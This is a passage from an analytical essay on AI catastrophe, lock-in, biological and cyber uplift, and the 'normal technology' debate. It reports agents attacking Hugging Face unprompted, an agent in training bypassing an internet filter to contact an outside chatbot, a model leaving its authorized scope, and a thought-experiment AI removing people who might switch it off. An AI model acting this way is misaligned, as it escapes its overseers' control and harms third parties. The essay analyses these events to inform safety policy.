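Deliberate lock-in requires AI systems that reliably keep the aims their makers give them. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that developers can't yet guarantee this even for a few days. But lock-in could still happen without that reliability, since systems with aims nobody intended might entrench themselves.

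Perfect storage also doesn't settle how to apply old values to new situations. A country can preserve every word of its constitution and still change what the words mean. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an AI could also store the founders' way of reasoning. That would help with disputes the founders could have understood, but the answer is less convincing for questions that appear a million years later. The third step is also doubtful, because powerful states rarely agree on anything for long, and several rival institutions with AGI might keep each other from locking anything in. But even a lock-in of a few centuries would be very serious for the people living under it.

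Narrow systems can also help entrench power. Cameras that recognize faces let a small police force watch a large city, and armed drones reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs. But people still have to repair the cameras and choose the targets. They can refuse, and they eventually need successors. This strong form of lock-in requires machines to replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a government needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of much the same thing. The tasks that machines can't do are weak links that protect people by keeping the government dependent on human cooperation.

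This is the best argument that the breadth of an AI's abilities affects what can be undone, although many narrow systems could have the same effect if they didn't need people to connect and update them.

### A million small risks

Shu and Wei also offer a formula for how the risk of irreversible loss adds up. If a system takes N actions, and each has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is

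1 − (1−p)^N.

If p is one in a million and the system takes a million actions, the probability of at least one occurrence is about 63%. If a company runs 10,000 copies and each takes 100 actions a day, they will reach a million actions in one day. To keep the daily probability at about 1%, the company would have to reduce p to one in a hundred million.

The calculation is correct, and it is a useful warning to anyone who judges a system by how rarely it makes a mistake. But the result depends on how many actions the system takes, not on how varied they are. If p is the same, a spam filter that permanently deletes a million messages has the same 63% chance of destroying something irreplaceable as a general agent that takes a million different actions. The formula also applies to people. If p were two in a million for office workers making the same million decisions, their chance of causing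 at least one irreversible loss would be 86%, and replacing them with the system would reduce the risk.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one system may fail together. If the million actions came in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group succeeded or failed as a whole, the probability of any loss would be about 0.1%, but each loss would come with 999 others. In this case, the formula overstates the probability of any loss and doesn't measure how severe the losses would be. A civilization may find it much harder to recover from 1,000 losses at once than from 1,000 separate losses.

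Breadth can raise p. A program that only sets fuel prices has a very small p, because its owner can change the price back within minutes. A general agent with access to email, bank accounts and software can delete records, send money abroad or publish secrets. But these powers come from the permissions its owner has given it, so the owner could keep p low by giving the agent read-only access to everything.

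Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, and almost no power to expand their own abilities without outside approval. They prove that people stay in control if these limits hold, but the limits already contain most of that conclusion. The proof assumes that people can list the irreversible decisions in advance and that the system can't get around the limits. Many small, reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one, as when an agency dismisses its experienced staff one at a time. Still, the limits are a good target for engineers, who can apply them without first proving that a system never makes mistakes.

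### Stopping a general system

Developers halted work on some of the world's most general AI systems several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also put off until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

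OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

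These decisions count against the idea that nobody can stop a general system once companies have invested heavily in it. OpenAI gave up time in a very competitive market. By shelving the release, it also kept the option of releasing the model later if further tests go well.

But the companies mostly paused their own research and a product the public did not yet have. Withdrawing a model after thousands of businesses had reorganized around it would be much harder. Customers would lose work they had paid for, and some might no longer have the staff to do it themselves. The pauses were also voluntary, and OpenAI restarted its largest run while rivals were still developing their own models. These events don't show that a company could sustain a year-long pause, or that a government could make every company stop together.

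A pause also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company linked it to its own agents only on 20 July. Stopping the agents then could not undo the break-in. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that AGI would speed up events so much that societies would lose the margin of error that has let them survive bad decisions. They do not measure this margin, and the Flash Crash showed that a fast narrow system can shrink it too. An automatic safeguard paused trading during that crash, but designers of a similar safeguard for a general agent would first have to decide which of the agent's many possible actions should trigger it.

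## Whether narrow systems could cause a civilizational catastrophe

A pause is useful only if it comes before the worst of the damage, and some damage could affect a whole civilization. Narrow systems might contribute to such damage in two ways. A single system might give somebody one very dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, or many systems might each do limited harm until societies could no longer cope with the total.

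*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. An existential risk also threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The Black Death was a catastrophe by the first definition, but European societies survived it.

### One damaged link

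When an economy depends on weak links, a small sector can do far more harm by failing than good by improving. Jones therefore warned that some of AI's risks may come sooner than its benefits, for example if someone used an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The weak-link formula gives an idea of the asymmetry. Suppose a sector accounts for 2% of the economy, as software does in America, and nothing else changes. The effect on total output depends on σ, which is lower when other work is a poorer substitute for the sector's:

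| What happens to the sector's output | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes limitless | +2% | +0.9% |
| It falls by half | −2% | −3% |
| It falls by 90% | −15% | −51% |
| It falls by 99% | −66% | −95% |

These figures assume that nobody repairs the sector or finds a way around it. In practice, engineers would start work at once, so the loss would depend heavily on how long the repair took. A narrow tool that disables a vital sector does as much damage as a general one that disables the same sector, because the loss doesn't depend on what else the attacker's tool can do.

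An attacker needs to exploit only one weakness in society, but to make a weapon he has to plan, obtain materials, do the practical work and escape notice. Failure at any of these steps can end the attempt, so the danger of a narrow tool depends on what its users can already do without it.

### Biological design tools and their users

Biological design tools are trained on data such as protein and DNA sequences to predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. They can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used two such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. In another case, researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for harmful chemicals, and within hours it had listed tens of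 thousands of candidates.

These results show that a narrow model can produce dangerous information, but making a weapon would take much more. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests confirming that it works. They treat designing a protein, designing a genome and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. The user of a design tool also has to ask it the right question, judge the answer and carry out the laboratory work.

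A general model can help with some of this. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from it than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed and help with problems. On a test of practical virology questions, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own areas. In another study, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

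If this help carried over to the laboratory, general models would make narrow tools useful to many more people.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether help from an LLM improves novices' performance in biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

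The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants only internet access. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

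People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times.

The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

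So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But the models date from mid-2025, and later ones may be more helpful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, practical skill is less of a barrier than such trials suggest.

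There is little evidence about newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices made a plan on paper with help from either the company's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was small and included a large outlier, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

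General models had probably not removed the need for practical skill by mid-2025. Whether they have since is unknown.

### General agents that run narrow tools

A general agent can also operate specialized tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on three tasks that required both biology and programming. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which junior researchers edited genes with the help of a group of agents that planned the experiments.

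In such combinations, the narrow tool still does the specialized work, while the agent does some of what a trained user would have done. This could remove several points where an attacker's plan might fail. But someone still has to obtain the robot and the materials, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, although Chan and colleagues warn that these checks may miss AI-designed sequences that look very different.

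A state laboratory with skilled staff may gain relatively little from this help. The larger change could be that more people are able to attempt an attack. Jones observes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare, and asks his audience to imagine a world in which everyone had them.

Suppose everyone able to cause a catastrophe has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If 1,000 people have that ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it is about 1% a year. If 100,000 people have it, the chance is about 63%. A general agent could greatly increase the danger by giving more people this ability, even if the worst possible attack became no worse. A narrow tool that anyone could use could do the same, because the increase comes from ease of use. Breadth is one way to make a tool easier to use, since a general agent can explain the tool or run it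 for the user.

### Hacking and general ability

In cybersecurity, the most dangerous abilities that AI companies have reported come from general models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, above "High" in its safety framework. Astra can also write essays and solve mathematical problems, so a general system can be dangerous in one field.

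Broad abilities probably help an AI system with hacking. Breaking into a network may involve reading unfamiliar code, working out how the network is set up, and changing the plan when something fails. A narrow program that scans for known flaws can do only a small part of this. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at finding flaws in other people's software, even if the company training it did not intend to build a hacking tool.

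But the rating can't show how much of the danger comes from breadth. OpenAI applies the scale to its own models, so there is no rated purpose-built hacking system to compare with Astra. Earlier general models also fell short of "Critical", so breadth alone is not enough to reach that rating. To separate breadth from capability, researchers would need to compare Astra with a system built with similar resources but trained only on code and networks.

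Hacking also involves fewer physical steps than a biological attack. The novices in the laboratory trial had to keep cells alive, while an agent may be able to carry out much of a cyberattack from the computer where it runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this way, without anyone telling them to. A biological attack may therefore be harder to carry out than a cyberattack. It may also be harder for a society to recover from, because a company can often restore its data from backups, but no one can recall a virus that is spreading between people.

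### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, which she calls decisive, from one that builds up over time. The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes control of the world's resources to make more paperclips and removes anyone who might switch it off.

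She calls the second kind accumulative. Smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until some event causes a collapse from which they can't recover. The two kinds differ in three ways:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Quickly, through almost everything | Through particular parts of society, which then affect each other |
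| How it becomes a catastrophe | One system gains more and more control | Disruptions add up and make recovery harder |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040:

1. Fake videos and personalized propaganda make it hard for people to agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals break into household devices, and governments use AI to watch their citizens, who trust them less and speak less freely.
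3. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A few companies control most of the technology, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents.
5. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer know whom to believe, which hampers the repair work, and errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
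6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh thinks her argument also applies to narrow systems with extreme abilities, and much of her scenario supports this. A program that only recognizes faces can help a government watch its citizens, and the Flash Crash involved programs that only traded. Breadth matters more at the third step, where new jobs don't replace the lost ones because AI systems also do the new work, including their own maintenance. Only a general system or a very large collection of narrow ones could do all of that.

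One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more connected, and cites Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but it is weak evidence that civilization could collapse without recovering, because societies kept working and the same connections helped them share vaccines. Kasirzadeh describes how a collapse could happen, but she does not estimate how likely each step is.

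### Whether people would push back

Small harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. If AI systems cause 2 points of damage a year and people repair 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 10 points, where repairs match the new damage. If people repair only 4% a year, it levels off at 50. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the damage itself slows the repairs, since people who distrust each other cooperate less. The total could then keep rising even if the amount of new damage each year did not increase.

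In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticizes both this scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out much of how people would respond. He argues that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. Workers organize, voters demand new laws, and opponents of a technology sometimes attack it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023.

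Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China controls its companies more tightly. A disruption that causes a crisis in one place might therefore be manageable in another. He expects AI's future to branch many times. People may change its course before the most advanced systems exist, because they are already reacting to the prospect of them. He calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity".

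The welfare cases support part of his criticism. Robodebt did a great deal of harm, but recipients went to court and the government stopped. Anyone who had extrapolated from the scheme's first year would have missed this. Still, stopping it took more than four years, so how quickly the harm is repaired matters as well as people's resistance.

Resistance can also fail or make things worse. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a government that defeats an uprising may become more firmly entrenched. Kasirzadeh's story includes riots, and her wider analysis describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. But she doesn't describe any resistance that works. Outside the story, she proposes a remedy, a network of regulators who would each monitor one sector and share early signs of trouble. If it worked, the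 network would provide the kind of corrective feedback Jedlička finds missing.

His criticism makes a smooth decline into collapse seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out collapse. He acknowledges that the gradual scenarios could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that past escapes from dangerous technologies don't guarantee another. He also doesn't say when corrective feedback would be strong enough. That probably depends partly on how general the systems are, because general systems could help or mislead the courts and newsrooms that have corrected narrow ones.

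### Severe harm and lasting collapse

Both routes could lead to a disaster that kills millions of people without ending civilization. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish such a disaster from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that each step towards these outcomes needs its own evidence. Someone who shows that an AI could help start an epidemic must still explain why it would spread widely, why nobody could stop it, and why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

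The last of these steps is especially hard to establish because people live in many different places and conditions, and a recovery doesn't have to restore every earlier institution. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. This is a good reason to take narrow systems seriously as a possible cause of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

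Breadth affects the three outcomes differently. A narrow tool could do a great deal to start an extinction or collapse, because a virus spreads without further help from the AI that designed it. Unlike a virus or a blackout, a capable general system with harmful aims might plan around the people fighting it and keep finding new ways to prevent a recovery. A permanent loss of influence depends most on breadth, because replacing nearly everyone whose cooperation a government needs would take more than one narrow system.

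Governments can act before settling which outcome is likely. Jones calculates how much avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth. American policy often values preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing that risk would be worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of national income each year. The calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, which could change the answer a great deal. It counts only the lives of people alive today, so it applies equally to a catastrophe from which civilization would later recover.

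## The case that no threshold exists

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that the danger from AI will not jump at a particular moment. Many people who fear a catastrophe expect such a jump, usually when a company builds AGI. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will change society through the same slow steps as earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the title does not mean that AI is unimportant.

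### Why an announcement of AGI might change little

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use helped to end a war quickly. If a company announced AGI, people would argue about whether the claim was true, and a hospital, for example, would still have the same staff, software and rules the next day.

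Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come only as it spreads through the economy. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organizations eventually rearrange their work. Electricity went through these steps. Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove the machines through gears and belts, and owners who merely replaced it with electric equipment gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station, and computers and the internet also took decades.

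People can be slow to use even a feature they already have. In an O'Reilly article, Narayanan cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that 7% of paying ChatGPT users and fewer than 1% of free users were using one advanced capability on a given day.

Software engineering is a harder test, because AI now writes much of the code. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to the customer. They think AI mainly speeds up the writing. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to zero, she can finish 1.5 times as many projects, provided her other work takes as long as before. Someone must still find out what the customer wants and take responsibility for the result.

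On this view, no laboratory test can show whether a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. An AI can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients, however much medicine it knows. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognize AGI only after seeing its effects.

### What the adoption figures measure

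Narayanan and Kapoor warn against measuring diffusion by counting users. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (August 2026). If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 90% in a little over 11 years, or in about nine if it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often do. Two data points can't support a firm forecast, but this pace would be much faster than the 40 years in the electricity example and much slower than a sudden shock.

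Revenue has grown far more quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It has since passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026).

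Both trends can be real because the Census share counts each firm once, whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot a question or every department depends on it. Revenue also rises when existing customers use AI more. Suppose all of OpenAI's revenue came from American firms. If the number of firms using AI rose by 22% while revenue doubled, the average firm using AI would be spending about 64% more. But OpenAI also sells to consumers and to customers abroad, so the true figure could be quite different.

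Narayanan and Kapoor say that intensity of use matters. Of the two measures, revenue better reflects intensity, so its growth is some evidence against their expectation of slow diffusion. But a company can spend a great deal on AI without reorganizing its work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

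Those results would make sense if firms had adopted the agents but not yet reorganized work around them, like factories that bought electric motors but hadn't yet rearranged their machines. They would also make sense if the agents were not very useful, or if competition had forced firms to pass the savings on to customers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests comparing AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The comparison is fair for personal use but less helpful for hospitals and banks, because one person can start using a search engine without anyone else changing how they work.

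### Whether AI could install itself

AI could spread faster than electricity did if it can do much of the work of its own integration. Electricity could not redesign a factory, but a general-purpose agent might read a company's old software, write the code that connects it to the new system, draft new procedures and train the staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that a social media company's recommendation system could still need around a million lines of hand-written code besides its AI model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code. The need for hand-written code, which looked like a permanent obstacle in 2025, may therefore have been temporary.

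But some of the knowledge an agent would need is not written down anywhere. Companies may also refuse to share private data, and mistakes can do too much damage for the agent to learn by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have improved slowly because developers cannot let a car learn by crashing.

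Suppose AI could have instantly done the work that took up half of electricity's 40 years, while the rest took as long as before. The whole process would still have taken 20 years. To shorten it further, AI would also have to speed up the parts that depend on other people's trust and consent.

New companies might avoid much of this. In a 2026 interview with Narayanan, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested that firms designed around AI from the start could replace more human judgement than existing firms can. They would have no established departments to persuade, and if they were cheaper and better, they could take customers from older firms that were still reorganizing. Luna's shop in San Francisco is a discouraging example so far, since it lost money and its owners had to keep stepping in. But a shop is a difficult place to start, and a company that sells only software might do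 better.

Breadth affects how quickly a system spreads. A program that only sets fuel prices can't connect itself to the accounts or teach the manager how to use it, so its spread has to wait for people who can. A general agent could remove some of that delay, even if it set prices no better than the narrow program.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system that can write a flawless payment order has no power over a company's money until someone connects it to the bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who fear AGI often confuse capability with power. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials in his definition of "powerful AI". Proving a theorem is a capability, but whether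 a system may order materials depends on its owner.

They therefore want people to limit the power of AI systems, however capable the systems are. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to have to approve every action, because they expect that person to end up approving actions without checking them, or the system to lose out to a less safe competitor.

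Power and capability are distinct but not independent. The more capable a system is, the more people gain by giving it access, and the less reason they have to check its work, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. A capable system may also get access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The agents' environment mattered too, but limits that would contain a weak system may not contain a strong one, so engineers have to design those limits to match the system's capability.

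*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire clever people. Similarly, a capable AI system with money could hire people or use other AI systems to do what it could not do itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond that someone would first have to give it access to the money.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. The reply objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception in which speed is unusually important. The reply's counterexample is predicting the shapes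 of proteins, where it says earlier methods stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

This is good evidence that AI can far outperform people at tasks where speed is not the main obstacle, but not that people lose control when it does. AlphaFold is a narrow program, and scientists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the results.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

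Companies have good reasons not to let an unreliable system work alone. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can limit it to those tasks. If it could fail unpredictably at any task, the company can't safely leave it alone with important work. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

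He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without people. By this account, breadth currently limits autonomy. Robodebt's narrow program did high-stakes work with very little human review, and the results were bad.

If reliability improves, companies will have less reason to supervise their agents. Whether they still do so will depend partly on who pays for accidents. Suppose that removing supervision saves a company c dollars a year but adds a probability p of an accident that costs society L dollars. If the company would have to pay a share s of that cost, it profits from removing supervision when

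c > spL.

Suppose p is 1% and L is $500 million, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. If supervision costs the company $1 million a year, the company will keep it as long as it would otherwise have to pay more than 20% of the damage. Now suppose its competitors drop supervision and cut their prices, so that supervision also costs the company $3 million in lost profit. The company will then keep supervision only if it would otherwise have to pay more than 80%.

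Regulators can raise s through fines and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments ended races to cut safety this way in industries such as mining and steamboats. They also see a link between safety and success in self-driving cars. Waymo has been careful and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach. Uber, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake before the fatal crash, had to sell its self-driving unit.

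A car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these incentives worked badly for social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms caused. They expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media. A gradual loss of skills or of voters' influence would be more like social media, because it would be hard to trace to one company.

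The incentive also fails for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that a very large company might "take down civilization with it" before going out of business. They propose spreading power among many companies and helping societies withstand shocks. That would reduce the damage one company could do, but it would also create more competitors, each under pressure to keep up.

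Their argument leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This gap is important because a general who believes an enemy's weapons can fire without waiting for approval has a strong reason to let his own do the same. They expect less pressure between countries in peacetime, because most accidents would harm the careless country itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never produced a race like the one for nuclear weapons.

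Still, the pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes hold back a general system despite competition, at least before customers depend on it.

### Self-improvement as a possible exception

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It might remove the limits on how fast AI methods improve and cause some sudden effects, even if most of the economy adopted the results slowly. They therefore support early-warning systems for it. But they treat it as separate from AGI, because a system could match people at most work without being able to improve itself, or the reverse.

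Narayanan and Kapoor have since described the exception in different ways. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that their reasoning would hold even if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In a July 2026 talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. He still insisted that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

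In the same talk he separated four goals that people often treat as one: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that reaching one doesn't guarantee any of the others. A self-improving system might get much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and still lack creativity. A cancer drug designed by a superintelligent system would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

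The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with the whole approach. The project's team expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to 10 years and to produce models so capable that today's lists of what AI can't do become irrelevant. That would be a strong reply if such a loop began, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Even highly capable models would not remove every delay. They might design shorter trials or predict side effects accurately, but regulators would need time to learn whether they could trust them.

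As Jones's warning about weak links implies, an attacker doesn't have to wait for clinical trials or for an industry to reorganize. This is a more serious problem for the diffusion argument than the speed of self-improvement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, although Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Slow diffusion can give workers and regulators time to adapt, but it protects much less against harm that a single system can do from a laboratory.

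### Gradual change can still be very large

Mounk said in the interview that he agreed with Narayanan about the speed of AI's effects but was unsure whether they agreed about the scale. People often run these questions together, and a simple model shows why they shouldn't. Suppose a technology's effect on society follows an S-shaped curve:

effect at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t−m))).

K is the final size of the effect, r sets how fast it arrives, and m is the midpoint. If r is 0.11 a year, the effect takes about 40 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its final size. The curve is smooth for any K, so we can't infer the size of the change from the absence of a threshold.

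The fastest yearly change is Kr/4, so a technology with 10 times the final effect of another but a tenth of the speed will cause no more change in its fastest year. In the early years, a small effect that is well under way can also look almost the same as a large one that has barely begun. We therefore can't tell from the rise in the Census share from 18% to 22% how large AI's effect will eventually be.

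Narayanan and Kapoor note that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and mattered because of how long it lasted. An economy that grows just 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century.

Some people on both sides of the debate agree that there will be no sharp break. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. According to the article, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to be continuous, though it would speed up greatly once AI automated AI research. They still think the next decade could bring superintelligence and even structures built around a star to collect its energy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further in separating how fast change comes from how large it is, and accepts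 that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035.

Narayanan doesn't think the eventual change will be small. *AGI is not a milestone*, which he wrote with Kapoor, called a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. But by July 2026 he was comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution and saying that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. A change that large would be a civilizational transition even without a threshold.

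The remaining disagreement is about what people will do afterwards. Narayanan expects them to control AI much as crane operators control a machine that does the heavy lifting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI can do the thinking that earlier machines only helped people do, so there may eventually be no jobs left to move to. This is a real difference in kind, but how much work remains will also depend on what machines can do physically and what people want other people to do.

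For now, the evidence favours Narayanan. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". Mounk objects that this may reflect an early stage of the technology. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

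A more direct test would be to track the work that he and Kapoor expect people to keep. If AI gradually took over deciding what to build and answering for the result, the engineers could end up with nothing important left to decide, even if there were never a particular day when they lost their jobs to AGI.

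## Whether narrow tools could take the place of general systems

Narayanan expects people to stay in charge of AI as it spreads. Writers who doubt this have looked for ways to get most of AI's benefits from systems that are narrower or have less freedom to act.

### A world of services

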